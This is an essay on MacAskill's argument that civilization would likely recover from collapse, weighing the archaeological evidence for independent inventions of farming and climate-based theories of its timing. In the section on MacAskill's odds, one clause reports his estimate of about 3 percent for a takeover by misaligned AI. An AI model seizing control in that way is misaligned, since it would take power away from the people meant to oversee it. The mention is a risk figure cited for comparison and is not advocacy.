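# Independent inventions of farming and the case for civilizational recovery in What We Owe the Future

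## What does MacAskill argue about farming and recovery?

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, wrote *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to defend longtermism. He cofounded the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization he also cofounded, he explained longtermism as the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. He bases this view on three claims: future people matter morally, there could be enormous numbers of them, and people alive now can affect the world they will live in.

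Anyone who accepts those claims has a special reason to ask whether a disaster would be permanent. MacAskill borrows a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which the blogger Scott Alexander retells in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* (2022). In a world of ten billion people, one nuclear war kills nine billion and a slightly bigger one kills everybody. Parfit held that the difference between the two wars is greater than that between peace and the smaller war, because the bigger war also prevents all future generations. The comparison assumes that the billion survivors of the smaller war have a long and worthwhile future. If they never rebuilt, much of the future that Parfit counted as saved might be lost. MacAskill considers this possibility in chapter 6.

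MacAskill defines civilizational collapse as an event in which society loses the ability to make most industrial and postindustrial technology. The video channel A Happier World repeats this definition in its summary of the chapter. Recovery is the return of industrial technology after such a collapse. A world of peasants and craftsmen, much like Europe in 1700, would therefore count as collapsed even though people still farmed.

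Archaeologists distinguish between cultivation, domestication and farming, which everyday speech runs together. Cultivation is preparing ground for plants, sowing them and tending them, and people can do it with wild plants. Domestication is inherited change in a plant or animal caused by human management. Domesticated cereals, for instance, hold their ripe grain in the ear until somebody threshes it, instead of shedding it as wild cereals do. Farming, or agriculture, is a way of life in which cultivated crops or herded animals supply much of the food. An origin is independent if people in a region began cultivation or domestication without taking the idea or the crops from farmers elsewhere. Similarly, archaeologists call a state primary if it formed with no existing state to copy and none to impose itself by conquest.

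In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill dates the start of agriculture to about 12,000 years ago, the first cities to 6,000 years ago and the industrial era to around 250 years ago. Our species is some 300,000 years old, so it lived without farming for nearly all of its history. Farming began around the time the Pleistocene, the epoch of repeated ice ages, gave way to the warm and comparatively stable Holocene about 11,700 years ago.

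Whether people who lost farming would get it back depends on what MacAskill calls contingency, the extent to which an outcome depended on particular events or conditions and would otherwise have come much later or never. His example of high contingency is *Jane Eyre*, a novel that nobody would have written if Charlotte Brontë had not. He guesses that the extinction of the glyptodonts, giant armored relatives of the armadillo, had low contingency. If the hunters who killed the last of them had held back, other hunters would probably have killed them later. The recovery argument holds only if the invention of farming was more like the glyptodonts' extinction than like *Jane Eyre*.

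### The argument in four steps

MacAskill draws first on past disasters. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans, and Europe's population was back to its old level two centuries later. In Hiroshima the atomic bomb destroyed or damaged about ninety percent of the buildings, yet trains were running again, on a limited service, the day after, and the population passed its prewar level within about a decade. Rome is the slow case: the city did not regain its ancient peak of about a million people until the 1930s. In each of these cases an outside world survived to trade with the victims, send help or supply settlers. As A Happier World points out, no collapse on record has killed more than a fifth of humanity, so there is no global precedent to consult, and the case for recovery has to proceed by steps:

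1. Many people would survive even a very severe catastrophe.
2. The survivors would still have crops, and much of the knowledge needed to grow them and to make other things.
3. If they or their descendants lost farming all the same, people could invent it again, as people in several regions once did independently.
4. A society that farms could in time bring back industry.

MacAskill first considers a catastrophe that kills 99 percent of humanity, leaving about 80 million people, roughly as many as were alive in 2500 BC. In the book's *End Notes*, he concedes that the comparison is imperfect, since a population just reduced by a disaster may be in a worse position than one that was always small.

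The second step of the argument depends on farming skill and written knowledge being widespread. MacAskill notes that about two-thirds of the developing world's three billion rural people live in some 475 million small farm households, working plots of less than two hectares. A war aimed at the cities and arsenals of the great powers would leave many of them alive, and they depend less on diesel and bank credit than a Kansas wheat grower does. For written knowledge, he counts at least 230,000 libraries in the few countries, including Mexico, Indonesia and South Africa, that have no mutual protection alliance with a nuclear power.

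MacAskill also doubts that climate change would end farming. *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1*, by the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022), quotes and criticizes a passage in which MacAskill considers warming of seven to ten degrees. MacAskill expects enormous harm to poor agrarian countries in the tropics, which he calls a colossal injustice. But he thinks temperate regions would suffer less, farmers could adapt, and land now frozen would open up at higher latitudes, so he finds it hard to see how even this much warming could lead directly to collapse. He admits that most research stops below five degrees.

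MacAskill is most openly unsure about the last step, from farming to industry. In AD 1500, he writes, the peoples of the Americas had farmed for thousands of years and were not close to having industrial technology, and nobody knows when, or whether, they would have industrialized without European colonization. He answers that knowledge of industrial processes would very likely outlast a collapse, so survivors would face fewer barriers than the first industrializers did. That is reasonable, but if a collapse were deep enough to wipe out farming, it would be odd to count on the survivors' descendants still knowing how to make steel.

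### When independent invention matters

Given the definition of collapse, the history of the first farmers matters only in an especially bad case, where farming is lost along with industry. Survivors who still have seed, tools and neighbors who know how to use them can plant crops without reinventing farming.

Luisa Rodriguez examined that world in a long draft she wrote in 2019 and 2020. The Forethought Foundation, which MacAskill directed, paid for the work, and MacAskill gave guidance and feedback on the larger project. Rodriguez worries most about a recovery that takes longer than a human lifetime, because much more could be lost once everybody who ran the old systems, or at least saw them running, has died. Her pessimistic case is a return to hunting and gathering. Even then she sees reason for optimism, because farming began in several places and at different times, which suggests to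 her that the discoveries and habits it requires are not especially rare.

The fact that farming arose independently in several regions is strong evidence that it does not take a freak accident. A single origin would be much weaker evidence. Suppose ten regions had no contact with each other, and each had a 1 percent chance of developing farming during the Holocene. The chance that two or more would do so is about 0.4 percent. If each region's chance was 50 percent, it is about 99 percent. These numbers are invented, but the argument does depend on two conditions. First, the regions have to be separate trials, so if farmers in one valley got their seed from another, the two valleys count once. Second, the survivors of a collapse would need to face conditions like those in which farming first arose. Rodriguez observes that the known origins fall at around the same time, and that the leading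 explanation is the end of the last glacial period. She concludes that new agricultural revolutions would follow as long as the climate stayed friendly, which is a substantial condition.

Industry, unlike farming, arose only once. The commentary in *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse* discusses the suggestion that industrialization may therefore have been a "lucky shot". It replies, as Rodriguez does, that by the eighteenth century goods and ideas traveled so widely that the first industrial revolution could spread before a second had time to start elsewhere. The single origin is therefore little evidence for or against luck. Farming is the better test because the first farmers lived in regions with little or no contact with one another.

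According to Alexander, MacAskill also argues that farming would be much easier to invent the second time, because people would have the seeds of modern, highly bred crops and would at least know that farming was possible. The historical precedent applies even if nothing survives from the old world, but it doesn't show how quickly farming would return, and the first farmers came very late in the history of our species. Seeds and the memory of farming could shorten the wait if they lasted until people wanted to use them.

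MacAskill cites two works for this part of the chapter. Notes 73 and 74 both cite Balter 2007, a news feature in *Science* by the journalist Michael Balter about research into when and where people first domesticated crops. Note 75 cites a 2001 paper by Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger, who argue that the climate made farming impossible in the Pleistocene and all but certain in the Holocene. The notes give only the references, without saying what MacAskill takes from either work. Judging by their subjects, he seems to cite Balter's article for the origins of farming and the 2001 paper for their timing. Neither is a study of how people behave after a collapse, so MacAskill himself makes the inference from the first farmers to future survivors.

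### The odds MacAskill gives

In a note to chapter 2, MacAskill gives his credences, or degrees of belief expressed as probabilities, and warns that they are extraordinarily uncertain. He gives about a 1 percent chance to a catastrophe this century that returns the world to preindustrial technology. His credence in recovery from such a catastrophe is 95 percent or more if today's natural resources are still in the ground, but below 90 percent if people have already used up the easily accessible fossil fuels.

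Multiplying the chance of the catastrophe by the chance of no recovery gives the risk of a collapse that lasts:

- With present resources, 1% × 5% or less = at most 0.05%, or one in 2,000.
- With the accessible fossil fuels gone, 1% × more than 10% = more than 0.1%, or one in 1,000.

Losing the fuels thus at least doubles the risk. For comparison, MacAskill puts the total risk of civilization ending this century at between 0.1 and 1 percent, excluding a takeover by misaligned AI, which he puts at about 3 percent. He also gives a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills billions. If nearly all the disasters that could undo industry would kill billions, he must think that about nine in ten catastrophes of that size would leave industry standing. His confidence would then rest mostly on industry surviving a catastrophe, rather than on civilization recovering after industry is lost.

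MacAskill gives no separate probability that a collapse would destroy farming, but we can work out what his 95 percent chance of recovery requires. If we assume, generously, that any society that farms will eventually regain industry, recovery fails only when a collapse destroys farming and nobody reinvents it. If reinvention were impossible, the 95 percent figure would hold only if at most one collapse in twenty destroyed farming. If reinvention had a 90 percent chance, the figure would hold even if half of all collapses destroyed farming. The more likely a collapse is to destroy farming, then, the more MacAskill's figure depends on the archaeological evidence that people would invent it again.

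Schliesser's main complaint about the chapter also applies to this calculation. He objects that MacAskill treats a breakdown of international coordination and a long technological stagnation as separate risks, each at around one in three, when the first would plainly make the second more likely. Similarly, a world that has burned its easily accessible coal would be hotter and perhaps more prone to conflict, so the 1 percent figure may rise as the odds of recovery fall. It is therefore safer to treat 0.1 percent as a lower bound than as an estimate.

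Rodriguez put the chance of recovery even higher than MacAskill did, at between 97 and 99.99 percent. She guessed how long rebuilding would take, then estimated how likely a natural disaster was to cause human extinction first. That method leaves out the possibility that a society survives but never industrializes, which is the outcome that most needs an estimate. When she published the draft, more than two years after writing it, she said she now thought lasting stagnation was somewhat more likely. Her main reason was that extreme warming might make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and that temperatures would not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years.

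MacAskill wrote in the same note to chapter 2 that his credences were very likely to change as he saw more evidence, and that he would probably disagree with several of them by the time the book was in print. They reflect his views when he finished writing in 2022, so quoting them as his present opinion would be a mistake.

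## How many times did farming begin independently?

Published counts of farming's independent origins range from three to 28, partly because of new excavations and partly because researchers disagree about what to count.

Nikolai Vavilov, a Russian agronomist who collected crops on five continents, was among the first to try to work out where farming began. He looked for the places where a crop had the most traditional varieties and wild relatives, and inferred that people had first domesticated it there. He named three centers of origin in 1924 and later as many as eight, according to *Toward Unifying Global Hotspots of Wild and Domesticated Biodiversity* (Pironon, Borrell and colleagues, 2020). But a crop can also diversify in a place it reached late. Vavilov suggested that people might have domesticated barley, emmer wheat and lentils in and around Ethiopia. Later research disproved this,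 according to *Unravelling domestication*, the introduction to a journal's 2025 theme issue.

The American crop scientist Jack Harlan kept the count to three in *Agricultural origins* (1971) by pairing regions that he suspected had influenced each other. He paired a compact center in the Near East with a "noncenter" in Africa, where people domesticated plants over thousands of kilometers. He likewise paired north China with Southeast Asia and the South Pacific, and Mesoamerica (Mexico and northern Central America) with South America.

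Jared Diamond, in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), asked where people had domesticated local species before crops or animals arrived from elsewhere. He considered five cases secure: Southwest Asia, China, Mesoamerica, the Andes (perhaps with Amazonia) and the eastern United States. He considered four more possible: the Sahel, tropical West Africa, Ethiopia and New Guinea.

Estimates have risen since then. Price and Bar-Yosef (2011), introducing the papers from a conference on the first farmers, counted at least ten places. Larson, Piperno and colleagues (2014), in *Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies*, counted at least 11 regions. Their map shows where people probably domesticated at least one plant or animal, and outlines the most widely accepted centers. For some of the other regions, the evidence is indirect. Domesticated forms of a local species turn up outside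 its native range, so people must have domesticated it earlier.

The highest figures include many places that contributed only one or two crops. The archaeologists Dorian Fuller and Tim Denham give at least 14 origins and perhaps 23 in a chapter of *The Convergent Evolution of Agriculture in Humans and Insects* (edited by Schultz, Gawne and Peregrine, 2021). To identify separate origins, they look for different regions, cultural traditions and crops. Roe and Arranz-Otaegui (2025), in *Biogeography of crop progenitors and wild plant resources in the terminal Pleistocene*, trace a figure of up to 24 potential centers to a 2009 review by Michael Purugganan and Fuller, and also point to a 2010 article by Fuller. Pironon and colleagues put the number at 24 to 28, but add that most researchers would not call all of these areas centers.

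### Cultivation, domestication or dependence on crops

The count would probably be highest if we could include every time people independently began cultivating plants. Larson and colleagues think it likely that people began cultivating the same crops more than once even within a single region, and that the plants later interbred. Researchers can't easily tell these separate starts apart using genetics or archaeology. People who sowed wild barley for a few generations and then gave up would leave little archaeological evidence.

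Domestication is easier to detect than cultivation because it changes the plant, but it lags far behind. In wheat, barley and rice, the non-shattering ear took some 2,000 to 4,000 years to become universal. A count of domestications might therefore omit a region where people cultivated plants for a thousand years and then stopped.

People came to depend on crops later still, often by thousands of years. Ahedo, Zurro and colleagues (2021) explain in *Let's go fishing* that the archaeologist Bruce Smith reserves the word "agriculture" for economies that get more than about 30 to 50 percent of their yearly calories from domesticated species. They analyzed 1,290 societies described by ethnographers and classed a quarter of them as mixed economies, in which no one way of getting food dominated. A society can evidently live this way for a long time without being in transition to full farming. A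 list of places where people came to depend on local crops before any arrived from outside would be much shorter than a list of places where they domesticated something.

### How archaeologists recognize a start

For cereals, the best evidence comes from charred ears. Each spikelet, the small unit that holds the grain, has a smooth scar if it dropped from a wild ear and a rough tear if somebody threshed it from a domesticated one. Fuller (2014) and his coauthors tracked the proportion of rough scars and the size of the grains over time for a range of seed crops. These two signs of domestication need not appear together. In the earliest Neolithic of West Asia, cereals already had grains of domesticated size, but their ears still dropped their spikelets as wild ears do. This is a main reason for thinking people cultivated wild cereals for up to a thousand years.

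Roots, tubers and bananas seldom leave charred seeds, so researchers look for starch grains on stone tools and for phytoliths, microscopic pieces of silica that form inside plants and survive in soil. These can identify a plant, but they often can't show that anyone planted it. *Prehistoric Plant Exploitation and Domestication* (Hebelstrup, Azariadis and colleagues, 2023) describes a grinding stone from Ohalo II in Israel that has wild barley starch on it and is almost 23,000 years old, more than 10,000 years older than farming. For some minor crops there is hardly any evidence of any kind. *Buckwheat* (2017), a review of the crop's origins in China, found only 26 archaeological and pollen records from all periods.

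Radiocarbon dating measures how long ago an organism died, and is most reliable when the laboratory dates the seed itself. Charcoal from the same layer can give the wrong date for the seed if the layers are mixed or the excavators have misread them. Tell Aswad, near Damascus, was long a main piece of evidence for the idea that West Asian farming began in the southern Levant. New excavations there led archaeologists to revise the site's chronology in 2003, which weakened that evidence.

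Geneticists trace a crop's origin by comparing its genome with those of living wild populations to find its closest relatives, but its true ancestors may have died out or moved. *Advances in Genomics Approaches Shed Light on Crop Domestication* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) describes a comparison of 1,083 cultivated and 446 wild rice samples that placed the origin of japonica rice around the Pearl River in southern China. Archaeologists find the early rice farmers farther north, in the Yangtze basin. DNA from human skeletons can show whether the first farmers in a place were newcomers or descendants of local hunter-gatherers, though those descendants could still have learned farming from neighbors.

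The table lists the main candidates. The dates are approximate, and the last column concerns independence from farmers in other regions.

| Region | Early crops | Years ago | Case for independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Asia | Einkorn, emmer, barley, lentil, pea, chickpea | Cultivation by 11,500; domesticated cereals by 10,500 | Very strong |
| North China | Foxtail and broomcorn millet | 10,000–8,000 | Strong, though contact with the Yangtze is possible |
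| South China (Yangtze) | Rice | Cultivation 10,000–8,000; mostly non-shattering by about 6,000 | Strong, with the same reservation |
| New Guinea highlands | Banana, taro, yams | 7,000–6,400, perhaps 10,000 | Strong for the later date |
| Mesoamerica | Squash, maize | Squash 10,000; maize 9,000 | Very strong |
| Andes and Amazonia | Squash, manioc, potato, quinoa | Squash about 10,000; others later | Strong for at least one start |
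| Eastern North America | Squash, sunflower, marsh elder, goosefoot | 5,000–3,800 | Strong for domestication, weaker for dependence on crops |
| African savannas | Sorghum, pearl millet | 5,500–4,500 | Moderate; livestock came first |
| Ethiopian highlands | T'ef, enset, finger millet | Poorly dated | Uncertain |
| India | Mung bean, horsegram, small millets | About 5,000–4,000 | Moderate; West Asian crops had reached the northwest |

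Larson and colleagues find two main periods of domestication, one from about 12,000 to 9,000 years ago and another from 7,000 to 4,000 years ago. Most of the species on their list belong to the later period, which began thousands of years after the ice age ended.

### Kuk Swamp

Diamond considered New Guinea only a possible independent origin of farming, and the case for it depends heavily on one site, Kuk Swamp. The swamp is in a highland valley of Papua New Guinea, about 1,550 meters above sea level. Jack Golson dug there in the 1970s and argued that people had gardened it for some 9,000 years. Many of the island's crops, including taro and bananas, also grow in Southeast Asia, so both the crops and the idea of planting them could have come from there.

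Denham, Golson and colleagues returned to the question in *Science* in 2003 with new excavations, radiocarbon dates and plant remains, and described three phases:

- **10,220–9,910 years ago:** pits, stake holes and channels on the edge of the wetland, which they took as signs of plant use and some cultivation.
- **6,950–6,440 years ago:** regularly spaced mounds, which would have kept the roots of crops above the wet ground.
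- **4,350–3,980 years ago:** networks of drainage ditches.

Researchers found taro starch on stone tools from the oldest phase and abundant banana phytoliths from the second. By then people had turned the surrounding forest into grassland, where bananas would be unlikely to flourish without help. All three phases predate the arrival of seafaring farmers from Southeast Asia roughly 3,300 years ago.

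The evidence for the oldest phase is the weakest. Water and tree roots can also make hollows and channels, and taro starch proves only that somebody processed taro. People grow these crops from cuttings and tubers, so archaeologists can't look for an equivalent of the non-shattering ear. Denham and colleagues dated the start of agriculture to the mounds, not to this earlier phase. Even if the first phase was entirely natural, New Guinea would still be on the list, with a date of nearly 7,000 years ago. It is unknown how much of their food people got from the gardens.

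### Eastern North America

Between about 5,000 and 3,800 years ago, people in the river valleys of eastern North America domesticated a squash, the sunflower, marsh elder (an oily-seeded relative of the sunflower) and a goosefoot related to quinoa. People in Mexico had domesticated squash and maize thousands of years earlier, so it is natural to suspect that the crops, or at least the idea of farming, came from there.

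The sunflower was the eastern North American crop most suspected of coming from Mexico. In 2001 archaeologists reported domesticated sunflower more than 4,000 years old from the Mexican state of Tabasco. But in 2011 Benjamin Blackman and colleagues compared genes that changed under domestication and found that Mexican and North American sunflowers both descend from plants domesticated in eastern North America. The same year, Logan Kistler and Beth Shapiro analyzed DNA from ancient goosefoot seeds and found that goosefoot was domesticated there too. The eastern squash and the Mexican pumpkin also have different wild ancestors. These findings fit Pickersgill's (2007) conclusion that people domesticated plants independently in four regions of the Americas, and a few species in more than one of them.

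DNA evidence can't rule out that a traveler brought the idea of farming to eastern North America. But a traveler would probably have brought seeds too, and no Mexican crop seems to have been grown there until long after the local ones. The more serious objection is that hunting, fishing and wild nuts remained important, and maize became a staple across much of the region only after about AD 900. Because maize was domesticated in Mexico, full agriculture in the region, by Smith's standard, may owe a good deal to Mexico.

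### One core area or several starts in West Asia?

Researchers agree that farming in West Asia began independently of other regions, but they dispute whether it began there only once. In *Breaking Ground*, Gopher, Lev-Yadun and Abbo (2022) argue that people with expert knowledge of plants deliberately and quickly domesticated a package of eight species about 10,500 years ago in a small part of what is now southeastern Turkey, and that other communities then adopted the package.

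Their evidence is botanical, genetic and archaeological. The wild ancestors of all eight crops grow together only in this area, and the wild ancestor of the chickpea grows nowhere else. A 1997 genetic study traced domesticated einkorn to wild stands near the Karacadağ mountains, and a 2002 study found that emmer came from the same area. The earliest domesticated cereals also come from there, according to Gopher and colleagues.

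Fuller, Willcox and Allaby (2012), in *Early agricultural pathways*, reject nearly every part of this account. They find that domestication was slow and took place over a wide area, with false starts and many species besides the famous eight. In their survey of site dates, domestication was under way earlier outside the core area than inside it. Roe and Arranz-Otaegui likewise report that Neolithic people did not live mainly on the eight crops.

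In 2013 Simone Riehl and colleagues widened the area further by describing Chogha Golan, a site in the foothills of Iran's Zagros Mountains where people lived for about 2,000 years, starting around 12,000 years ago. They used wild barley and other wild plants from the start and seem to have cultivated some of them. Domesticated-type emmer wheat appears only about 9,800 years ago, late enough to have come from farther west. The site is therefore better evidence for independent cultivation than for independent domestication.

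The genetic case for a single origin has also weakened. Studies that compare many markers across the genome tend to group all varieties of a crop on one branch, which looks like descent from a single domestication. Brown and Allaby examined that inference with simulations in *Reevaluation of the use of multilocus markers to study crop origins*. Two separately domesticated populations can interbreed until their descendants form a single branch, so a crop with two origins may look as if it had one.

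Barley shows how complicated a crop's ancestry can be. Allaby (2015), in *Barley domestication*, discusses a genomic study that found wild populations from across the Levant and beyond had contributed to the crop. In 2025, Guo and colleagues similarly concluded in *Nature* that domesticated barley is a mosaic of several wild populations, using genomes of wild and cultivated barley and DNA from archaeological grains. Barley's ears also stopped shattering in more than one way. A small deletion in either of two neighboring genes, *Btr1* or *Btr2*, is enough to keep the grain on the ear, and different cultivated barleys carry different deletions.

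None of this rules out a single start. Barley that farmers carried past wild stands would have picked up local genes by accident, and farmers of a single tradition could have favored both mutations. Human DNA evidence is harder to reconcile with the spread of one farming people. In 2016 two teams, led by Iosif Lazaridis and Farnaz Broushaki, found that the early farmers of the Zagros had different ancestors from those of the Levant and Anatolia. But farming could still have had a single start, because seeds and ideas can travel without many people moving.

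On balance, the evidence favors several connected starts in West Asia over one event. They don't add to the count of separate regions, because people within West Asia exchanged goods and knowledge, so their efforts were not independent. But they do affect how contingent the beginning of farming looks. Fuller and colleagues point out that the core-area model makes agriculture a great and rare invention by one select group. If many communities were instead taking up cultivation over the same few thousand years, the loss of any one of them would probably have made little difference.

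### Contact between regions

Crops spread within the Americas. According to Zhao and colleagues, people began domesticating maize in Mexico about 9,000 years ago and carried it, still only partly domesticated, to South America by about 6,500 years ago. Farmers in several places there then finished domesticating it. Maize is therefore not evidence that farming began independently in South America, but squash is. Larson and colleagues report that residues on human teeth from northern Peru show a squash had lost its bitterness by 9,200 years ago, some 800 years after the first signs of its domestication. People there therefore had a domesticated crop long before maize arrived.

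West Asia and China are far apart, and West Asian wheat reached China around 4,500 years ago, thousands of years after people there had begun growing millet and rice. It is harder to show that farming began independently in north and south China. Their crops differ, but no great barrier separates the Yellow River from the Yangtze, and the idea of farming could have spread between them without leaving a trace.

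Africa and India are the most doubtful cases. In both, people kept domesticated animals before they domesticated local crops, and the sheep and goats had come from West Asia. The herders who first grew sorghum or pearl millet already produced some of their food. Larson and colleagues call a domestication that outsiders inspired "secondary", and warn that researchers often can't tell it from a primary one. *The Origins of Agriculture as a Natural Experiment in Cultural Evolution*, which accepts at least six independent centers, mentions one argument for independence in Africa. The historian Christopher Ehret reconstructed three sets of early African farming words with no borrowings among them, as one would expect if people in three places had started farming on their own. But such vocabularies are hard to date, and people who learn a practice from others can coin their own word for it.

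A cautious minimum is six: West Asia, China, New Guinea, Mesoamerica, South America and eastern North America. This count treats China as one case and leaves out Africa and India. If farming has to mean dependence on crops, eastern North America probably doesn't qualify, and New Guinea might not either. A generous maximum is the 28 counted by Pironon and colleagues, which includes places that contributed only a single minor crop.

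Even if ideas traveled throughout the Americas, four independent cases remain: West Asia, China, New Guinea and the Americas as a whole. If each of ten isolated regions had a 1 percent chance of starting to farm, as in the earlier example, four or more would do so only about once in 500,000 tries.

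## Was farming bound to begin?

*Homo sapiens* lived for some 290,000 years without leaving any known trace of farming. Then people in regions as far apart as Syria, Mexico and New Guinea took it up within a few thousand years of each other. The long delay suggests that farming was hard to invent, which makes it strange that so many people managed it at nearly the same time. Most explanations therefore start with something that changed across the whole world as the last ice age ended.

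### The climate hypothesis

MacAskill cites the best-known explanation of this kind. In *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001) argue that the climate of the last ice age made farming impossible, and that competition between groups in the Holocene made it compulsory in the long run.

Their evidence for the first claim comes mainly from cores drilled in the Greenland ice sheet. The chemistry of each layer indicates how warm it was when the snow fell, and the dust indicates how dry the world was. Ice-age temperatures rose and fell sharply over centuries, and sometimes within a decade or two, whereas Holocene temperatures have been stable. Because nobody could have farmed on the ice sheet, the claim also needs evidence from elsewhere. Sediments off the coast of California show that sea temperatures there varied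 by about 8°C between 60,000 and 18,000 years ago, compared with about 2°C in the Holocene. Records from Italy, the Arabian Sea and the tropical Atlantic show similar instability.

Farmers need a few kinds of plant to do well in the same place year after year. Even now, bad weather destroys perhaps a tenth of a typical country's crops. Richerson and colleagues infer that ice-age farmers would have had crippling losses in most years, and that floods and droughts that now come once a century might have come once a decade. Stored grain can get a village through a winter, but seldom through several failed harvests in a row. Foragers were safer because they could switch to whatever had grown well that year.

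The ice-age world was also drier, and its air held about 190 parts per million of the carbon dioxide that plants need to grow, compared with about 250 at the start of the Holocene. Richerson and colleagues don't claim to know which of these handicaps mattered most.

Their argument also depends on how slowly people change the way they live. A community that moves to a diet of plants has to find new sources of protein, learn to remove toxins and reorganize its working year. In the fastest known case, in West Asia, the change from ordinary hunting and gathering to village farming took about 4,000 years. The ice-age climate never held steady for that long, so people would have lost any progress they had made.

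In the Holocene, a group that got more food from its land could keep that gain and support more people, and could then buy out, outfight or crowd out its neighbors. Richerson and colleagues call this a competitive ratchet. It requires only that groups with more intensive ways of getting food tend to replace the others, even if nobody prefers farming.

An older explanation, which the anthropologist Mark Cohen put forward in 1977, is that the world's population grew slowly until people had to farm. Richerson and colleagues reply that populations grow far too fast for this to explain such a long delay. They use the standard logistic equation:

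dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the number of people per square kilometer, K is the number the land can support, and r is the growth rate when land is plentiful. If a population starts at 1 percent of K and r is 1 percent a year, the time it takes to reach 99 percent of K is:

t = (1/0.01) × ln[(0.99 × 0.99)/(0.01 × 0.01)] ≈ 920 years

Even 10,000 people spreading across the Old World would fill it in about 1,400 years, so foragers must have run short of land many times during the ice age without becoming farmers. They made hardly any progress toward farming in 30,000 years of the ice age, then needed only a few thousand years to develop it. This counts against the alternative suggested by Robert Braidwood, who excavated early villages in Iraq, that people first needed time to get to know their plants.

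### Other explanations of the timing

The carbon dioxide part of the hypothesis is the easiest to test, because researchers can grow the wild ancestors of crops in air with ice-age levels of the gas. *Was Low Atmospheric CO2 during the Pleistocene a Limiting Factor* (Sage 1995) proposed that a global factor may have controlled when farming began, since it arose in so many places at about the same time. Cunniff (2016) describes an experiment that raised carbon dioxide by half, from a glacial to a postglacial level. The wild ancestors of several cereals grew significantly more, and one nearly doubled its weight.

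People eat the grain, though, rather than the whole plant, so Cunniff, Jones and Charles (2017) measured yields in *Yield responses of wild C3 and C4 crop progenitors to sub-ambient CO2*. Raising carbon dioxide from glacial to postglacial levels increased the yield of wild einkorn and barley by about 50 percent, but that of two wild millets by only 10 to 15 percent. Millets, like maize and sorghum, are C4 plants, which concentrate carbon dioxide inside their leaves and so suffer less when the air contains little of it. Low carbon dioxide would have been a serious handicap for a wheat farmer in Syria, but it can hardly have made farming impossible for a millet farmer in China. Carbon dioxide also began to rise two or three thousand years before temperatures did, so it can't by itself explain when farming began.

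The economist Andrea Matranga, in *The Ant and the Grasshopper* (2024), objects that parts of the tropics had a climate suitable for farming for tens of thousands of years, yet nobody farmed there. Richerson and colleagues maintain that tropical rainfall was highly variable too. Matranga thinks the decisive change was in the seasons. Because of shifts in the Earth's orbit, the difference between summer and winter sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere was greater 12,000 years ago than at any time in the previous 50,000 years. Some foragers responded by settling down to store wild food for the lean season, and living beside their stores all year made it easier for them to start planting.

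In Matranga's model, a band can either follow the food between a hill and a valley or stay on the hill and store what it gathers. Suppose nomads eat 1.5 units of food in July and 0.6 in December, while settlers eat 1 unit in each month. The nomads get more in total, 2.1 units instead of 2. But Matranga assumes that going hungry hurts more than a feast helps, and so adds the logarithms of the two amounts, which ranks the choices in the same order as multiplying the amounts. The product is 0.9 for moving and 1 for settling, so the band settles. If milder seasons gave the nomads 1.2 and 0.9 units, their product would be 1.08 and the band would stay nomadic.

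This would explain why people accepted a way of life that left them smaller. Foragers in the central Ohio Valley averaged 165 centimeters in height, and their bones had an average of 11 Harris lines, the marks left when a child stops growing and then starts again. The farmers who came after them were about three centimeters shorter but had only four lines. The farmers seem to have eaten less on average but starved less often.

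Matranga also divided the world into a grid and estimated how likely people in each square were to invent farming in any 500-year period. With other factors at their averages, the chance rises from 1 in 20,000 where temperatures are the same all year to 1 in 77 in the most seasonal places. But these estimates are based on only seven inventions of farming. In Mexico, people also grew some crops before they settled down or stored much food. The seven leave out New Guinea, where Kuk Swamp is so close to the equator that temperatures barely change through the year. Matranga's theory could explain farming there only if a dry season left people short of food.

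Gregory Dow, Clyde Reed and Nancy Olewiler proposed in 2009 that a sudden return to cold conditions led people to start farming. In Matranga's summary of their theory, populations grew while the climate was warm, and near-glacial conditions then drove foragers into the few hospitable areas. Crowding would have made wild food scarcer and planting more worthwhile. The Younger Dryas, a cold spell from about 12,900 to 11,600 years ago, is the obvious candidate. Richerson and colleagues object that about 15 similar swings earlier in the ice age did not lead to farming anywhere, and that most later origins of farming did not follow such a cold spell. They add that the Natufians, foragers of the Levant who had been living in villages and gathering wild cereals, went back to a mobile life during the Younger Dryas. A cold spell may have helped start farming in West Asia, but it can't explain the origins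 of farming worldwide.

Kavanagh, Vilela and colleagues (2018), in *Hindcasting global population densities reveals forces enabling the origin of agriculture*, tested more directly whether people began domesticating plants and animals in good times or bad. They built a statistical model of population density in 220 foraging societies, with environment, geography and culture explaining 77 percent of the variation. They used it to estimate how many people each part of the world could have supported between 21,000 and 4,000 years ago. In every known center of origin, conditions were improving and favored denser populations in the period when domestication began.

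That counts against desperation as the general cause, although the model estimates potential population densities, not actual ones. Weitzel and Codding (2016), in *Population growth as a driver of initial domestication in Eastern North America*, used archaeological sites and radiocarbon dates to track actual population, and found that it rose significantly in the thousand years before domestication. They suspect that people there had begun to outgrow their resources. A rising population fits either explanation, depending on whether the food supply kept pace. It fits Richerson and colleagues' account less well, since they expected no systematic sign of growing pressure just before a major innovation.

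Ahedo and colleagues write that many researchers now doubt that any single cause is enough to explain why farming began, but that the improvement in climate at the end of the Pleistocene clearly acted as a trigger.

### The previous warm period

The previous warm period is the biggest problem for the climate hypothesis. It ran from about 129,000 to 116,000 years ago, longer than the Holocene has lasted so far. Our species was already some 170,000 years old, yet nobody has found evidence that anyone farmed then. Low carbon dioxide can't have prevented farming, because Richerson and colleagues report that levels were higher then than in the Holocene and stayed high for about 20,000 years.

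They offer two replies. The first is that the climate may have been less steady than in the Holocene. One Greenland ice core suggests this, but a nearby core doesn't match it for that period, and other evidence points to about 10,000 stable years. The second is that people at the time still behaved like archaic humans and weren't capable of developing farming. That is hard to establish from stone tools and bones, and people weren't obviously unskilled. Lenton and Scheffer (2023), in *Spread of the cycles*, date the use of fire to make better tools to about 165,000 years ago.

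A simpler reply is that farming had fewer places to begin. *Homo sapiens* had not yet reached the Americas or New Guinea, so four of the six regions in the cautious count of independent origins had no people in them. *Climate change and the origins of agriculture* rejects the objection for another reason, attributing it to a misunderstanding of how the climate changed and of the ecological setting in which people began to farm.

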